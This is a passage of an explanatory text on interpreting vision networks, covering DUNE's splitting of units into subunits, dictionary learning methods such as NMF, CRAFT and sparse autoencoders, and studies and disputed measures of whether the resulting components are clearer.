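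The most direct evidence that the subunits affect a network's output comes from an experiment on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. The researchers asked it questions such as whether there was a cake in the image, and used gradients to find the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes". They then changed those subunits' activations and checked whether the model's new description still mentioned the cake and the other objects.

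Setting DUNE's chosen subunits to zero removed the target from 54% of descriptions, while the descriptions still mentioned 67% of the other objects. At a similar removal rate, the best autoencoder setting kept 60% of the other objects, and the best setting for the original units kept 41%. This suggests that DUNE's subunits are more specific than whole units, but we can't infer from this result whether the same is true in a CNN.

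The number of subunits doesn't reliably show how many patterns a unit mixes. The clustering algorithm finds the number of clusters itself, but that number depends on the minimum cluster size. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted this setting, or the number of responses they collected, to get about as many subunits as the autoencoders had components. In one run on DINOv2, with about four subunits per original unit on average, the method split 673 of the 768 units. With a larger minimum cluster size, it would probably have split fewer.

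DUNE currently applies only to linear layers and 1×1 convolutions. In VGG-16, where all the convolutions are 3×3, it therefore applies only to the fully connected layers. A larger filter is also a weighted sum, so its weights could in principle be divided in the same way, but the lists of contributions would be longer. In a ResNet-50 block, splitting the last 1×1 convolution separates only the correction F(x), not the input x that the shortcut adds to it.

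The subunits are also harder to interpret than their top images suggest. Most respond at least slightly to most images, and some of these responses are negative. In the example, the car subunit has an activation of 0.5 for the dog because of the shared edge weight. A real unit has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and many small shared weights can add up.

Finally, DUNE splits each unit separately. If 50 units in a layer all respond to wheels among other things, the result may be 50 wheel subunits, with nothing to indicate that they represent the same pattern. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing subunits whose activations are strongly correlated with those of others, but the output would no longer exactly match the original.

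## Can a whole layer be rewritten in clearer components?

Dictionary learning can avoid DUNE's duplicate subunits because it works on all of a layer's units together. It looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, from which we can approximately rebuild the layer's activations for any image. We call each direction a component. If 50 units share a wheel pattern, the dictionary may need only one component for it.

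### One product, three sets of rules

Suppose we write a layer's activations as a table A, with a row for each image (or image position) and a column for each unit. Dictionary learning approximates this table as a product,

A ≈ UV.

Each row of V is a direction, and U, the code, records how much of each direction an image contains. For example, take a layer of three units and a dictionary with a dog direction (2, 1, 0) and a car direction (0, 1, 2):

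| Photograph | Activations (row of A) | Code (row of U) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Car | (0, 2, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Dog beside a car | (4, 4, 4) | (2, 2) |

The second unit responds equally to dogs and cars, but the code keeps them apart.

The directions (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, −2) also give an exact solution, with the codes (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). The first direction stands for what dogs and cars share and the second for how they differ, and this pair is much harder to interpret. The choice of dictionary therefore depends on the rules we impose.

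Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V, so components can only add to each other. In the example, this rules out the second solution and leaves only the dog and car directions, though their order and scale can still vary. With real activations, several non-negative solutions may fit about equally well.

In k-means clustering, each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the method replaces every image with the average of its cluster. With two clusters, the photograph of both has to share a cluster with either the dog or the car. If it is grouped with the dog, their average is (4, 3, 2), and the total squared error is 10. A third cluster would remove the error, but "dog beside a car" would then be a separate pattern.

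A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has more directions than the layer has units, but it uses only a few of them for each image. It can therefore represent features in superposition, which the other two methods can't do well with a short dictionary. It also learns a formula for computing the code, so it doesn't have to search for the code of each new image.

### ACE and CRAFT

TCAV requires a researcher to think of a concept before testing it. In 2019, Ghorbani and three co-authors automated this step with a method called ACE. It cuts photographs of one class into segments at several scales, so a segment might be a patch of fur, an ear or most of a dog. It enlarges each segment, runs it through the frozen network and groups the activations with k-means. ACE then uses TCAV to test whether each cluster matters to the class. K-means assigns each segment to only one cluster, even if the segment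 contains both a wheel and a headlight. An enlarged segment also looks unlike the photographs the network was trained on.

CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to a layer's activations for crops of photographs, so one crop can contain several components. If a component still seems to mix several patterns, CRAFT can factorise the activations of an earlier layer to separate them.

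To score a component's importance, CRAFT multiplies the code for each component by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and lets the rest of the network calculate the class score. After many repetitions, the importance of component k is

(average variance of the score when only k's multiplier changes) / (total variance of the score).

This is a total Sobol index. If the score is 2m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers, the two components have importances of 4/5 and 1/5. If the score is m₁ × m₂, neither component has any effect without the other, and each has an importance of 4/7. Unlike a TCAV score, this index accounts for the size of the effect.

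In CRAFT's user study, people saw explanations of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. CRAFT significantly improved their predictions in two of the three scenarios. Predicting decisions is a more demanding test than judging whether the crops for a component look alike, though it doesn't show that each component has a single meaning.

### The sparse autoencoder's loss

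An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, which calculates the code. For a list x of activations, the version that Zhang and colleagues call a ReLU SAE computes

a = ReLU(W(x − c) + e), and x′ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where a is the code, d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, and training sets the weights W and the constants b, c and e. Training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large codes and so pushes most of their entries to zero.

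The penalty also shrinks the entries that remain. Suppose an image's activations are 4 times a direction of length 1. The loss is then (4 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 4 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the SAE would use a code of 3 instead of 4, and it would set the code to 0 for any component with a true strength below 1. A direction ten times as long needs a code only a tenth as large, so without some correction, training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and not make the code any sparser.

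A Top-K SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the k highest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses directly how many components may be active.

### Curves that fall between the units

Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of GoogLeNet, each SAE having two to eight times as many components as its layer had units. She took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and activate the layer weakly. She interpreted components using feature visualisation and dataset examples from ten equal bands of each component's activation range.

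The ten known curve detectors leave gaps between their orientations. When Gorton tested her components with drawn curves, some components closely matched the known detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. Drawn curves provide better evidence than a grid of photographs because their orientation and radius are known exactly.

Other units split into several components. Unit 44 in layer conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not categorise, separated into components for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and complex line patterns. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side. It seems to split into a component for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries in the same orientation.

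Her most striking example is unit 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of the three components that contribute most to it, two each detect one of the curves, but the third responds to both. Gorton suspected that this third component was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve component fell, while those of the two single-curve components rose.

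This fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't prove it. A higher penalty favours whichever description needs less code, and the network might still use the double curve as a single feature. She describes the work as a very early report. She thinks her examples reflect a general trend but doesn't try to show this systematically.

She had also trained some of the SAEs on only one of a layer's parallel branches, assuming each feature would stay within a branch. When she later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, even the component most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The components she had already found remain valid, but SAEs trained on one branch will miss features spread over several.

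Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, therefore used whole layers when he moved on to mixed4a through mixed4e. He trained Top-K SAEs with 16 times as many components as inputs and allowed 32 to be active at once. Top-K SAEs have fewer "dead" components that rarely or never activate. Bozoukov cites an ordinary SAE for a language model that had only 12 million of its 34 million components in use.

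In mixed4b, Bozoukov found that components concentrated in the 5×5 branch responded to animals facing or positioned to the left or right. In mixed4d and mixed4e, these components were more specific to particular species, while components for colour relied heavily on the 1×1 branch of mixed4d. He also traced a path from components for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through one for animals in mixed4c, to components for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. These are again examples rather than a full catalogue. He doesn't report what happens to unit 55 in mixed4e, which responds to cats and cars and would be an obvious test case.

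### Are the components clearer to people?

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used the usual choice between two photographs to compare units with components. They tested 80 units each from ResNet-50 and VGG-16. To find a matching component for each unit, they took the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly, used CRAFT to factorise the whole layer's activations for these images into ten components, and kept the component that was most often the strongest.

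| Experiment | Accuracy with units | Accuracy with components |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The "matched categories" experiments were designed to stop people from finding the answer by elimination. If the strongly activating images show dogs, for example, the weakly activating ones should also show dogs, or at least related animals. Colin and colleagues concede that this worked only partly. Still, the advantage of components over units on ResNet-50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so elimination is unlikely to explain it. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the second row implies that they knew it in 52% of trials with units and 70% with components.

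The advantage was larger in deeper layers. Judging by gradients, the components affected the network's output about as much as the units did, or slightly more in VGG-16. So the improvement doesn't come from choosing clear patterns that have no effect on the output.

But the experiment tested only one of the ten components for each unit. If a unit responds to wheels and clock faces, the wheel component might be clear while the clock faces remain mixed with something else. Each dictionary also described only 300 images. The results show that a clearer direction often exists near a unit, but not that a single dictionary can make a whole layer clear. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for full layers to future work.

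Colin and colleagues found the units of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 about equally easy to interpret, but ResNet-50's components were significantly easier to interpret than VGG-16's. To explain this, they measured how closely each component lines up with a single unit, on a scale from 0 (equal weights on all units) to 1 (all weight on one unit). The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. They interpreted ResNet-50's lower average as a sign of more superposition, but rotating the features would lower it even without more superposition.

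They used NMF because an SAE can learn directions with negative values, which can't occur after a rectifier, and because NMF is more stable. We therefore can't infer from their results how well people would do with SAE components.

Evidence for SAEs comes mainly from other kinds of model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024) compared 100 random SAE components of a language model with 100 random units. A second language model wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations on new text. The components were significantly easier to explain. But in *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of a model that processes both images and text, human raters found the components only slightly more interpretable than the units, and both highly interpretable.

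### How much is lost in the rewriting?

The components describe the reconstructed activations, but the network uses the original ones. One measure of the difference is the share of variance left unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance of the activations from their average. In the k-means example, the squared error is 10 and the total squared distance is 24, so 42% of the variance is unexplained.

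Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, report this measure for a 512-unit layer of a CNN trained on microscope images of nerve cells, some from patients with Parkinson's disease. Accuracy is how often a simple classifier trained on the code correctly tells healthy cells from three disease mutations. With the original activations, it is 90.3%.

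| Components | Sparsity penalty | Average number active | Variance unexplained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 800 | 2.7 | 73% | 88.5% |
| 2,048 | 800 | 4.2 | 53% | 89.6% |
| 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 30% | 89.9% |
| 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

A larger dictionary reduces the error, while a higher penalty makes the code sparser but increases the error. Park and colleagues interpreted the components at the highest penalty, 3,200, because it separated structures such as the nuclear envelope well. In their table, that setting leaves 72% of the variance unexplained.

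The accuracy drop of only about two percentage points may understate how much the missing part matters, because the classifier was trained on the new code, whereas the later layers of a frozen network can't adapt to it. A fairer test is to put the reconstructed activations back into the original network. In the comparison with DUNE, this lowered accuracy on DINOv2 but hardly at all on ConvNeXt V2. The missing part is therefore less of a concern for that CNN, unless accuracy fell sharply in a single class without much changing the average, as happened with the bed unit.

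### Different runs, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same language-model activations can learn quite different components if their random starting weights differ. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to list the features a network really has. The standard SAE in the comparison with DUNE had the same problem on a vision transformer.

Archetypal SAEs, introduced in 2025, are one remedy. They require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the example with three photographs, (2, 2, 2) is allowed because it is halfway between the dog and the car, but (5, 0, 0) is not. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. In the DUNE comparison, archetypal SAEs were far more consistent between runs than the standard SAE.

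Stable directions can still be wrong, since the rule might give the same misleading average in every run. A component that appears in only one run may nevertheless predict the network's behaviour on new images and change its output when ablated. But when a dictionary is unstable, we can't conclude that the network lacks a feature just because one SAE didn't find it.

### When the dictionary grows

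A dictionary also has no obvious right size. As it grows, a component for dogs may split into components for several breeds. Such splits can be hard to judge. In Gorton's fur boundary example, we could say that the SAE separated two meanings of unit 376, or that it split one meaning, "boundary", into a general case and a special case.

The sparsity penalty can also favour components that represent combinations. In the first example, suppose the directions have length 1. The photograph of a dog beside a car needs a code of 4.47 for the dog and 4.47 for the car, a total of 8.94. A single direction for "dog beside a car" would need only 6.93. If the dictionary has room and the combination is common enough, the SAE may learn this third component, even if the network treats dogs and cars separately.

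When this happens, the general component can also fail to respond to some of the inputs it should cover. Zhang and colleagues examined an SAE for a language model in which one component mostly responded to words with an "s" near the start. It missed 682 of the words and word fragments that begin with "s", and 306 of these activated a component for "st" instead, which is known as absorption. By analogy, a "dog" component might stay inactive for poodles because a "poodle" component activates instead, and a researcher who ablated "dog" would then underestimate how much the network relies on detecting dogs.

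Matryoshka SAEs address this with nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, which encourages it to keep general components. Another approach is to match a human concept to a combination of components. Zhang and colleagues tried this with image embeddings from DINOv3. The best single component of a ReLU SAE identified photographs of tench, a fish, with an F1-score of 0.45. Requiring five components to be active together raised the score to 0.77. But such combinations are harder to inspect, and for 12 of the 15 image and text concepts in the study, a single component of a Top-K SAE did best.

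### Disputed measures of clarity

Researchers also disagree about how to measure whether a component is monosemantic. Some measures need labelled concepts. For example, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes one that trains a predictor to relate components to labelled attributes. Like Network Dissection, these measures can miss a clear pattern that has no label.

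The MonoSemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), doesn't use labels. It uses a separate image model to compare the images that activate a component, giving more weight to those that activate it strongly. In a large study, people tended to judge the higher-scoring of two components as more focused on a single concept. SAE components scored higher than the original units even when the SAE had no more components than the layer had units, so the improvement isn't just from having more components.

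Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, object that the score depends heavily on the encoder. The average similarity between two images is 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with a convolutional version of DINOv3. A component that responded to random images would therefore score as fairly coherent with CLIP. When they scored the same SAEs with each encoder, the scores were always highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

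Their own measure needs no encoder. For every pair of images that activate a component, it divides the number of components active in both images by the number active in at least one, then averages over the pairs. If one image activates "wing", "beak" and "sky", and another activates "wing", "beak" and "branch", the pair scores 2/4 = 0.5. On SAEs for DINOv3, the measure mostly agreed with the MonoSemanticity score, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings.

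However, the score measures how similar whole images are, not whether a component has one meaning. A component for the colour red could score low because red things appear in all kinds of scenes. A component that mixed lawn mowers with grass could score high because the two usually appear together. A component's score also depends on the other components in the dictionary, so splitting the others could change its score even if the component stayed the same.

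None of these scores shows by itself that a component reflects something the network has learned. SAEs can find interpretable components even in language models with random weights, perhaps because the input already contains such patterns and the random layers preserve them. Common summary scores often fail to distinguish these components from ones that depend on training. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network would help, as with heat maps.
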